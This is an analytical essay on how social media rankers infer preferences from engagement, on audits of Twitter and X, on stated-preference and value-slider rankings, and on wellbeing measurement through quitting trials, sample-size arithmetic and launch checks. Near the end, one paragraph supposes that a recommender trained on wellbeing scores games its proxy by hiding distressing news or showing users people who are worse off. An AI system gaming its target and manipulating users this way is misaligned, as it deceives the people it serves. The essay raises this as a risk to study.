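Companies have good reasons to infer users' preferences from behaviour. Users give up a second or two of attention when they click but nothing when they state an opinion, and they find it hard to describe tastes they have never put into words. Relying on behaviour also lets a company avoid deciding what is good for its users. But when a user watches a video to the end, the company has to make four assumptions to conclude that the ranker should show her more like it.

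Treating a view as evidence of interest assumes that the user decided to watch. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* points out that views presumably became weaker evidence when Twitter began to play videos automatically.

Treating a click as a preference assumes that the user knew what she was getting. People often click on an item to find out what it is, so the click reflects a guess, and a misleading thumbnail gets clicks by making people guess wrong.

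Inferring what a user wants from her behaviour assumes that her wants are consistent. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. A host who judges only by the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl in either case.

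It also assumes that a user who wants this video wants more like it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports on a user who liked one post about a conspiracy theory and then got an unwanted flood of similar posts. Even where all four assumptions hold, a user's behaviour reveals only her preferences among the videos the ranker showed her.

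Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform could care only about its users' happiness and still make them worse off if it treats their behaviour as evidence of what they want. Critics usually blame bad feeds on companies that put revenue first.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who goes through a feed one item at a time, with two selves sharing the decisions. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self chooses whether to stay or leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. They treat what the reflective self wants as what the person actually wants.

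The outcome depends on four quantities:

- v, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested
- W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time
- q, the probability, after each item, that the reflective self's interest continues
- p, the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness"

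A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. After that the user goes on scrolling until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. So:

value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user stays away.

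Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The reflective self would like to see ten items and gain 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, the user stays away | 0 |

A platform that tracks visit length would count the first four rows as steady progress, then suddenly lose the user, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, visits are longest at the setting where they have no value to the user.

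Better content also lengthens visits. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.93, a visit lasts 14 items, the same as when p is 0.8, but it is worth 7 to the user instead of 1. The platform cannot distinguish the two cases by visit length. The number of users might help, because users with better things to do would leave first, so long visits from a shrinking audience would be a bad sign.

Moreishness isn't always harmful, since posts that are hard to stop reading may also be more enjoyable. If each item's value rose with moreishness, say as 1.5 + 0.4p, the value of a visit would rise from 5 to 6 as p went from 0 to 0.5, and would fall to zero only at about p = 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the content that maximizes engagement can differ from the content that is best for users in two ways. It can be more moreish, or it can hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving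 less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They also show that maximizing engagement is nearly optimal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

The user in this model estimates the value of a visit accurately and never forms a habit, which may not be true of real people. Someone who underestimates her own scrolling would still open the app when p is 0.9, look at 19 items on average, and lose 4 each visit. The platform's figures would then show no sudden drop.

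### What Twitter users said in February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users whether they wanted the tweets the ranker chose for them. Over two weeks in February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets of their engagement-ranked timeline. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed.

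Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. They judged what each tweet's author was feeling and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged which way the tweet leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their feelings about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent). Some people took part more than once, and there were 1,730 completed surveys in total. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

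The reverse-chronological tweets are a useful comparison because they come from accounts the user chose to follow. If someone follows angry people, both sets of tweets will be angry, and any difference between them comes from the ranker. The table gives the average difference in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between participants' chronological timelines.

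| Outcome | Engagement-ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
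| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger expressed by authors was 0.75. Readers felt more of every emotion in the survey, and anger rose most. The researchers had expected the ranker's choices to leave people happier and less angry, because Twitter tests its rankers for whether users come back. Results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, answered the questions about the tweets' content. Non-political tweets counted as having no partisanship and no hostility, so the two effects of 0.24 may partly reflect a larger number of political tweets rather than more extreme ones.

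Participants slightly preferred the ranker's choices overall, so engagement is some guide to what people say they want. For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones to the ones the ranker chose. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so for politics, people's stated preferences conflict with the preferences their behavior suggests. Engagement is therefore a poor proxy for stated preferences in the part of the feed where provocation is most common.

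### A timeline built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline ranked by stated preferences. For each person, they scored the roughly twenty tweets that person had rated, giving 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's own ranking, and more happiness.

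The new timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. The researchers found no significant difference in how readers felt about either side after reading the two timelines.

A feed can match what its users ask for and still do little for relations between them. A user who wants fewer insults in her feed may mean fewer insults aimed at her. But the tilt toward users' own side may partly result from the small pool of tweets. Engagement ranking had selected about half of them, and users might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if the pool had held more. In a variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile tweets became much rarer and readers did not see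 more of their own side. The direction of the effect can also depend on the kind of group. Amanda Agan and colleagues found that on Facebook, ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, compared with ranking by engagement.

The audit has other limits. Compared with Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey, the participants were younger (53% were under 35, against 33%) and more often Democrats (56% against 43%). They rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The ranker also influenced the chronological timeline, because people follow accounts that the ranker has shown them, and people who post learn to write what spreads. Both effects would make the ranker look less harmful than it is. On the other hand, feelings recorded straight after each tweet may not last. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*,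 Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and found no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

### X after 2023

These figures describe Twitter in early 2023, before it became X. Later audits find a similar pattern in what the ranker selects. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. A language model controlled each account and played one of 14 characters, whose backgrounds and politics came from American census and polling data. It read posts and decided whether to like them, follow the author, read the replies or move on.

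In the chronological feed, 3.9% of posts were toxic and 14.0% were polarizing, meaning that they set social groups against each other in moral terms. The algorithmic feed had 39% more toxic posts (about 5.4% of posts) and 32% more polarizing posts (about 18.5%). Accounts with left-leaning characters saw 80% more toxic posts, while those with right-leaning characters saw no significant change. Part of the difference between the feeds arises because the algorithmic feed also draws on accounts that the user does not follow.

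*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that X's default feed showed more posts from the far-right party AfD than from any other party, and suggested that AfD politicians may simply attract more likes and reposts.

Neither audit asked people what they wanted to see, and accounts run by language models have no preferences to report. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses the 2023 data, notes a common criticism of automated audits: a ranker may only reflect what it has learned about users' preferences, and automated accounts can't show whether it has learned them correctly. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (September 2026) still relies on the audit by Milli and colleagues for the claim that X amplifies divisive posts its users say they don't want. All of this evidence was collected before X released its 2026 ranker.

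### Adding predicted answers to the score

To rank by stated preferences, a company first has to collect them, for example by asking a small sample of users, next to a post, whether it was worth their time. (Surveys about life satisfaction measure a different target, wellbeing.) The company then trains a model on the answers, using the same kind of data it uses to predict clicks. For each candidate post, the model estimates the probability that the user would say yes, and this estimate becomes another weighted term in the value model.

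In the value-model example, where a reply counts ten times as much as a like, post A scored 0.70 and post B scored 0.30. If the model gives A a 0.2 chance of being "worth my time" and B a 0.5 chance, adding a survey term with weight w makes A's score 0.70 + 0.2w and B's score 0.30 + 0.5w.

| Weight on the survey term | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

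B ranks above A once w exceeds 0.40/0.30, or about 1.33. A company that gave the survey term a weight of 1 could truthfully say that it ranks by what users tell it, but A would still come first.

Few people answer surveys, and a model trained on so little data tends to predict close to the average for every post. If it gave post A a chance of 0.33 and post B a chance of 0.37, the order would change only if the weight exceeded 10. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. A company can correct for this by counting the answers of rarely responding groups more heavily, but only for differences that it records.

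Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, in which a company uses a few thousand survey answers to judge how far to trust engagement instead of optimizing for the answers themselves. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower survey ratings, the company should rely on engagement less. The company can also compare ratings across visits of different lengths. If ratings rise with the length of a visit at first and then fall, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. It could also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the example above, with p at 0.8, the user wanted ten items and saw fourteen. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making regret over the extra time a target in its own right, since people who never open an app have no time on it to regret.

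Rankers that predict survey answers can also be gamed. They sort posts by those predictions, so posts with overly high predictions will rise to the top. Creators can learn to make a post look worthwhile without making it so, for instance by using a calm tone and citing a scientific study. The company can find prediction errors by continuing to survey users about the top-ranked posts. A click-trained ranker lacks this protection because clicks are both what it predicts and the only check on its predictions. Surveys would still miss overrated posts that also mislead their readers.

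### Learning from complaints and return visits

Explicit feedback can also come from sources other than surveys. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* used clicks on "See less often" to infer value in an experiment on the notifications Twitter sends to recommend tweets.

A simplified example shows how the inference works. Suppose that users value half of all notifications, retweet 2% of all notifications, and retweet only 0.1% of those on which they click "See less often". If the 0.1% rate holds for all notifications that users don't value, these account for 0.05 of the 2 percentage points. The other 97.5% of retweets are of tweets that users value, so a retweet is strong evidence that the user values the tweet.

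The same calculation fails for clicks, because people usually open a tweet before deciding that they want fewer like it. Suppose half of all notifications were worthless, and users opened 10% of all notifications but 30% of the worthless ones. Opened worthless notifications would then make up 15% of the total, more than the 10% that were opened, and the estimated probability that an opened tweet has value would be negative. Almost every estimate from the researchers' simplest model was negative. They got sensible results only after accounting for the fact that opening a tweet makes a complaint more likely. A click then raised the estimated probability that the user valued the tweet from 0.5 to 0.65, while watching its video raised it to 0.77 and replying to 0.93.

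The figure for replies is suspiciously high. People argue with tweets that annoy them, and if they seldom then click "See less often", the method counts their arguments as signs of value. Using likes instead of those clicks would not help, since Twitter users also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. The estimates also depend on the rough assumption that notifications sent at random had no value and that half of those chosen by the ranker had some.

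If, as in the two-selves model, the impulsive self keeps people scrolling and the reflective self decides whether to open the app, then return visits are better evidence of considered preferences than anything that happens during a visit. Arpit Agarwal and colleagues have built a "System 2 recommender" on this idea, using the psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking. As Milli and colleagues describe it, the recommender models the timing of users' returns to judge whether its recommendations matched their deeper preferences. If two videos each hold viewers for ten minutes, but people come back the next day after one and the next week after the other, such a system would favour the first.

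*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a related model. Users visit more often when the value of what they have seen exceeds a natural rate of decay, and less often when it falls short. Interest also declines with long use, which gives a platform that cares about the long term a reason to suggest a break. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) shows in theory that ranking by engagement can greatly reduce the value users get, and that a platform can recover much of that value without measuring it. Because a platform shows several items at once, it can put risky items that some users might love next to popular ones and lose little engagement in the short term. For a platform that cares enough about the future, this comes close to the best possible engagement and value.

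Return visits are also behaviour, and they reveal considered preferences only if the reflective self decides to open the app. A notification or a habit can bring back the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of their model, but they point out that formal models of addiction include it because past use changes how much people enjoy later use. Platforms that train on retention, such as Kuaishou and Pinterest, already use much the same signal as a System 2 recommender but interpret it differently.

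### Letting users choose the values

A user can also state preferences about a whole feed at once. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people choose which human values their feed should promote, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model, GPT-4o, rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The user gave every value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's score was the weighted sum of its ratings. If a user set caring to 1, wealth to −1 and every other value to 0, a post rated 5 for caring and 2 for wealth would score 3.

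GPT-4o's ratings were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual rater's were. The researchers then tested whether people could recognize feeds ranked by particular values. In March 2025, 141 X users filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed an extension that collected posts from their own algorithmic feeds. Each user saw two unlabelled feeds of twenty posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and had to say which contained more content reflecting that value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 89.7% for feeds ranked by caring and 47.1% for feeds ranked by avoiding upsetting other people.

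In a second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognized their own feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. The rate did not fall much further beyond two sliders. Among the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the settings correlated moderately with their questionnaire answers, at 0.39 on average.

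For those 47 people, the order of the value-ranked feed had almost no relation to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). X's order gave the most prominence to pleasure and novelty, while the users' settings promoted values such as caring, equality and tolerance the most. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankers do not reflect the values users want to see. This goes further than their evidence, because the experiments measured whether people could recognize their feeds and how hard the sliders were to use, not whether people preferred to read the reordered feeds. X's engagement-based ranker had also already selected the posts, so the experiments changed only their order.

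Sliders largely avoid the shortage of answers, since a user sets them once instead of rating post after post. They also show users the trade-offs that affect them. But the ranker now depends on a language model's assessment of each post, and creators who discover that caring posts rank well could write posts that merely sound caring.

### Whether people mean what they say

People who tell a survey that they want more science and fewer insults may be describing their considered wishes or the person they would like to be. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two in a study of Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed.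 They gave significantly more coins to news sources rated as high quality by NewsGuard, a company that scores the reliability of news outlets. Their reactions in the first task showed no such preference.

Of the 38 people who passed the screening, 34 showed a gap, meaning they reacted to a low-quality post but gave its category one coin or none. This is a low bar, because ten coins over eight posts averages 1.25 per post, so a person who gave a category one coin had hardly rejected it.

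Kim and colleagues interviewed 21 of the people with a gap and analyzed 20 of the interviews. To make participants less concerned with looking good, the researchers asked them to design a feed for someone else. Each participant picked one of three invented young people (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a conservative) and ranked or discarded fifteen posts for that person. The resulting feeds differed from a feed sorted by total engagement even more than random orderings did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. They mixed left and right about as much as the engagement feed, unlike the stated-preference timeline that Milli and colleagues simulated. But the researchers had deliberately balanced the fifteen posts, and the task may have introduced a new problem, because people readily recommend things to others that they wouldn't choose for themselves.

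Interview participants also cared about the balance of the whole feed, which a per-post survey cannot record. One placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would not get only one kind of content. A value model that scores each post separately does not account for the posts around it.

Four participants ended up with feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so on purpose, reasoning that a social media company wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy feeds, but they knew too little about American politics and news outlets to tell which sources were reliable and chose posts that grabbed attention instead.

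## Wellbeing as the target

A user can get the feed she asks for and still be worse off for the hours she spends on it. This is one reason to have recommender systems aim for wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for her, as the 2021 problem list suggested. Companies more often say they aim for "satisfaction", which can mean satisfaction with a post, a session, an app or a whole life.

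| What the person judges | A typical question |
|---|---|
| A post | Was this post worth your time? |
| A session | Are you glad you spent the last half hour here? |
| A platform | Would you be sorry if this app disappeared? |
| Her life | How satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10? |

Suppose a student opens a video app at eleven at night, planning to watch for ten minutes, and watches for ninety. She would rate nearly every video four out of five. She regrets the session, but she would be sorry to lose the app because her friends trade jokes from it. After a term of too little sleep, she is less satisfied with her life. The term would still be a success as measured by the video ratings used to train a ranker, or by a survey asking whether she would miss the app.

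A user can also be glad to have seen a post that upset her. For example, a post saying that a friend is ill might spoil her evening but lead her to phone the friend. A ranker that maximized her mood in the minutes after each post would hide that post.

Satisfaction with a platform also depends on who else uses it. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) describes a study led by Leonardo Bursztyn in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When asked about giving up the app together with most of their campus, they were on average willing to pay for it to happen. So students may want to keep an app even though they would prefer that nobody had it.

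### Measuring mood, life satisfaction and bad experiences

Researchers measure mood by asking about it repeatedly. Ethan Kross and colleagues, whose 2013 study the 2021 list cites, texted 82 people five times a day for two weeks. The more someone used Facebook between two messages, the worse they felt at the next one. Asking often captures feelings that people would forget by the end of the month, but few people would put up with it for long. In larger studies, researchers ask people how much of the time during the past four weeks they felt happy, depressed or anxious.

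People answering life-satisfaction scales rate their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. These scales come closest to what wellbeing means, but they are the least sensitive to the effects of any single app.

Other surveys ask about particular bad experiences. In 2021 Instagram asked a random sample of users about 22 of them, from bullying to seeing too many ads. The survey, called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), grew out of work by Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant. According to internal slides from Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, each person answered questions about five randomly chosen problems and said whether each had happened in the last seven days, longer ago or never.

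Among respondents, 51.6% reported at least one of the five problems in the past week. The share was 57.3% among 16- and 17-year-olds and 31.2% among people 45 and over. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, the youngest group, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. A question about a specific event in the past week is easier to answer accurately than one about how an app has affected your life. But BEEF counted only harms, and some of them don't involve a ranker. For example, people who reported unwanted sexual advances said these came through direct messages 68.6% of the time.

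The University of Southern California Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) covers good experiences as well and compares platforms. It asks a representative sample of 1,965 Americans whether they have had an experience on a platform that affected them negatively, seen something there that was bad for the world, learned something useful, or felt connected to someone. The Neely Center follows the same panel over time, and no platform controls the questions. Motyl reports in *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* that by January 2025, bad experiences were mostly holding steady and good ones were increasing on some platforms. Fewer people were using social media by then, so some of the change may reflect which users had left.

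### People who quit

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that click-maximizing platforms had addicted many users and decreased their wellbeing. The best test of the wellbeing claim is to pay people to leave these platforms and see whether their wellbeing improves.

The largest such trials ran in the six weeks before the American presidential election of 2020. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The trials therefore measure the effect of five extra weeks away. Because both groups deactivated, both knew they were in a quitting study, so the six-week group was less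 likely to report feeling better only because they thought the researchers expected it.

On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, and people who left Instagram improved by 0.041. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance after they corrected for testing many outcomes. An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy produce an average improvement of 0.27. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved more, by 0.111, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Employees of Meta, which owns both platforms, co-wrote the paper, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

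Reviews of smaller trials report larger effects. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 articles covering 5,544 students and adults and found an average improvement in wellbeing of 0.17, which it describes as small. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (June 2026) pooled 35 studies with 7,160 people and found improvements of 0.22 for depressive symptoms and 0.36 for wellbeing. The uncertainty range for the wellbeing estimate is wide, from 0.10 to 0.63. The Facebook trial had more than twice as many participants as those 35 studies combined, and its estimate for mood is a sixth of their estimate for wellbeing.

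Part of this gap may be real, because someone who quits only one app can open another. Phone records from the 2020 trials showed that deactivating Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but cut total time on apps by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent none of the freed time offline. Reviewers also disagree about the same studies. In 2024 Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found no effect distinguishable from zero. *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, by Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, reanalysed his data to account for how long people had stayed off and concluded that there were benefits.

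These trials may also be a poor test of the harms critics attribute to social media. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) points out that critics worry about teenagers who join and stay for years alongside everyone they know, whereas the trials mostly study adults who quit for a few weeks while their friends carry on. A girl who learned at 13 to compare herself with influencers may keep the habit through three weeks away. If her friends still arrange everything online, quitting may also leave her out. Felton accepts that a short trial can instead overstate the benefit of quitting, if it lifts someone's mood only while it is new. Trials with teenagers are scarce. The UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) had 13- to 17-year-olds try a limit of 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9pm to 7am or removal of the apps, but the study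 was small, qualitative and not designed to measure an effect.

### Campuses that joined

Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time in 2004 and 2005. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used this staggered rollout as a natural experiment, comparing changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all students alike in those years. They found that Facebook worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which Allcott and colleagues note is about 40% larger than their own estimate of the effect of quitting.

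The study covers two of the things Felton finds missing from the trials, because these students were joining and their classmates were joining with them. According to WellBeing International (2026), the Happier Lives Institute argues that an effect of this size matters a great deal when it applies to millions or billions of young people.

But Facebook had no news feed at the time. Whatever made those students feel worse, it cannot have been a ranked feed.

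### The ranker's share

The quitting trials do not isolate the effect of ranking either. People who deactivate Facebook lose their friends' posts, their groups and the ads, as well as Facebook's ranking of them. They then spend most of the freed time on apps such as TikTok and YouTube, which also rank what they show, so a harm common to all engagement-ranked feeds would mostly not appear in the results.

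The World Happiness Report (2026) adds suggestive evidence from Latin American surveys, in which people who use platforms built for communication are happier, while heavy users of platforms with algorithmic feeds are less satisfied with their lives. Ranking could cause this pattern, but so could unhappy people scrolling more. Allcott and colleagues tried such comparisons on their own data and found that the results were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Algorithmic platforms also differ from one another. In a survey that Haidt and Rausch ran with the Harris Poll, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished that TikTok had never existed, compared with 15% for YouTube, although both rely heavily on recommendation.

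Researchers can isolate the ranker's effect only by keeping people on the same platform and changing nothing but the order of posts. Milli and colleagues did something close to this on Twitter and found that engagement-ranked tweets left readers angrier, but also slightly happier, immediately after reading. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which re-ranked people's feeds over a longer period, found no detectable effect on wellbeing. The 2021 claim that using these platforms lowers wellbeing is therefore probably right, with a small effect on average and perhaps a larger one for young women, but there is little evidence that maximizing clicks was the cause.

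### "Addicted many users"

The other half of the claim depends on what counts as addiction. The word became a legal issue in 2026, when juries found against Meta and YouTube in cases about addictive design. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who describes two camps. Some researchers argue that compulsive use resembles addiction closely enough to justify the diagnosis, because people lose control, feel something like withdrawal and carry on despite harm. Others reply that the studies rely on self-reports, that some findings have not been replicated, and that many heavy users have no serious impairment unless they already had problems.

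Nesi thinks the word is wrong for the vast majority of users and would keep it for the small number who cannot stop even though their use significantly impairs their lives. Techdirt, which opposes the verdicts, takes this as support. But if 1% of a billion users met her definition, that would still be ten million people.

A feed can also waste people's time without addicting them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user never forms a habit but still stays longer than she wanted. Her regret is a reason to change the feed even if she has no diagnosable disorder.

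### Why a ranker can't simply maximize wellbeing

A company gets few answers about wellbeing, and each one covers too many posts for the company to tell which ones mattered. Someone who sees 200 posts a day sees 5,600 in the four weeks covered by the usual mood question, but gives only one answer for all of them.

Wellbeing also changes slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2021 that adaptation can cancel out attempts to improve it, and that people are bad at forecasting their own wellbeing. If a better feed improved users' moods for only a month, a company that surveyed them in week three would find an improvement that would be gone by month six.

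Most of what makes people happy or unhappy happens outside social media. In the 2020 trials, Republicans scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on the mood index than Democrats, after controlling for other characteristics. That gap is eight times the effect of leaving Facebook. In the international survey of 15-year-olds used in the World Happiness Report, a sense of belonging at school made about six times as much difference to girls' life satisfaction as social media use did. Such factors add noise even to a randomized test, and only a large sample can average it out.

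For a test with two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. The top line comes to 15.68, so halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

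| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | about 215 | an average psychological treatment |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 | midway between leaving Instagram and leaving Facebook |
| 0.03 | about 17,400 | half the effect of leaving Facebook |
| 0.006 | about 436,000 | a tenth of the effect of leaving Facebook |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a single change to a ranker, since a new weight on replies is unlikely to affect wellbeing as much as leaving the platform altogether. About 6% of the Facebook users whom Meta invited to the 2020 study clicked on the invitation. Even if everyone who clicked had answered, filling both groups would have taken nearly 14 million invitations. Facebook could do that occasionally, but hardly for every change it tests. Surveying the same people before and after the change would cut the number of people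 needed by about half if their two answers correlate at 0.7.

The formula may also explain why small trials produce such large estimates. Among the seven earlier trials that Allcott and colleagues compared with their own, the largest effect was 0.47, from a trial with 140 people. With 70 people in each group, an estimate has to exceed about 0.33 to be statistically significant. If researchers are more likely to publish significant results than null ones, small trials will overstate the benefit of quitting, and so will reviews that pool them.

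### Wellbeing as a check on launches

Given these numbers, wellbeing can't serve as a training signal for individual posts, but a company could still use it to decide what to launch. It would keep its existing ranker, survey a sample of users in each test, and reject any change that lowered their reported wellbeing by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.03, it would again need about 17,400 people per group to be reasonably sure of clearing a harmless change. Small harms would still get through. Twenty launches that each lowered wellbeing by 0.01 could all pass, for a total drop of 0.2, more than three times the effect of leaving Facebook.

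A long-running comparison group, or holdout, catches harms that build up in this way. The company withholds months of changes from some users and then compares them with everyone else. In its 2021 BEEF survey, Instagram asked the same questions of ordinary users and of a holdout that had not received six months of changes by the teams responsible for problems such as bullying. Instagram sized the survey to detect a difference of one percentage point. For a problem that affects 10% of users, this takes about 14,100 answers per group, or roughly 62,000 people per group, because each person answered questions about only five of the 22 problems.

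Users with the new version reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting, but more worry about how Instagram used their data. A company could test half a year of ranking changes the same way, but like a shorter A/B test, the holdout would miss harms that spread from one group to the other.

Companies can also measure wellbeing without acting on the results. Béjar told Tansa's Japanese investigation *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* that when employees proposed targets based on the harm people were experiencing, "those goals would disappear" in review by senior executives. In documents he gave to the US Senate, Bejar (2023) wrote that Instagram had not adopted all of his team's recommendations on regular measurement and goal setting.

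In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020), Jonathan Stray, whose work the 2021 list cites, proposed that a company identify the community its system affects and choose a measure with that community's help. The company would use the measure to judge managers, train the algorithm, or both, and revise it as results come in. A measure for judging managers can be slow and sparse because a team needs it only a few times a year. If it covers the whole community, it can also capture harm to people who don't use the product, and cases like the campus where students would pay to be rid of an app they all use.

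Stray cited Facebook's adoption of meaningful social interactions as one of two main examples of a company already moving in this direction. The internal documents that came out a year later undercut the example by showing how the metric's points worked.

### Whether a company should steer moods

Some people would object to a wellbeing ranker even if it worked, because they don't want a company managing their feelings. For a week in 2012, Facebook showed some of about 690,000 users fewer cheerful posts and others fewer sad ones to see whether this would change what they posted. The effect was very small, but the study caused an outcry when it appeared in 2014, largely because Facebook had not asked the users' permission. A ranker trained on wellbeing would do something similar to all users continuously. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested using machine learning to model what people find pleasant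 and how stimuli affect their emotions. A company with such a model could also use it to sell advertising.

A recommender that optimizes for wellbeing survey scores could also game its target, since those scores are a proxy for how someone's life is going. It could raise them by hiding news of a friend's illness or by showing users people who are worse off.

The usual reply is that rankers already affect moods, as Twitter's did by making readers angrier, whether or not a company measures the effect. This is a good argument for measuring the effect but a weaker one for optimizing it, because optimizing would replace an accidental effect with a learned one. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering depends on that difference.

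The objection is weaker when a company uses wellbeing only to check launches. The company doesn't train the ranker to predict which posts lift a particular person's mood, and it learns only whether a change left thousands of people better or worse off on average. But the company still decides which feelings count, and if it runs enough tests, it will select changes that improve survey answers, whether or not they improve wellbeing.

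Users could also make that decision themselves, with controls like the value sliders that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested. The student with the video app could ask for a feed that ends after ten minutes, but she would have to ask before eleven at night, when she is already watching.

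## Approval across divided groups as the target

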